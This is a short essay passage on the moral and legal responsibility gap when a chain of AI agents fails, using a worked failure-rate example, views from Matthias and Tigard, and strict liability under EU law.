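Matthias (2004), in *The Responsibility Gap*, argued that it may be unfair to hold anyone responsible for a machine that learns, because its makers can no longer predict or control what it does. A chain of agents seems to make this worse. Suppose V misreads 10% of labels, and P and C each skip 5% of their checks. If these errors are independent and either check would catch a misread label, one job in 4,000 fails (0.1 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.00025). Each supplier may have delivered the reliability it promised, so it is hard to fault any of them.

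The opposing view is that people still made the important decisions. Someone connected the three agents, could have calculated the failure rate and chose to let them control a sprinkler valve. Tigard (2021) argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that responsibility is a flexible practice that can adapt to new technology. The law can also make a company pay without proof that anyone was careless, as the EU directive does.

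These positions are partly about different things. Strict liability can settle who pays the family, even if no individual deserves moral blame for a one-in-4,000 failure. The stronger evidence for a gap is practical, since the operator may be unable to recover its €400,000 if its contracts cap liability, and there may be nobody to claim from if an agent's owner is unknown. A team can avoid much of this by delegating tasks with serious consequences only to agents that an identified person or company has agreed to answer for.
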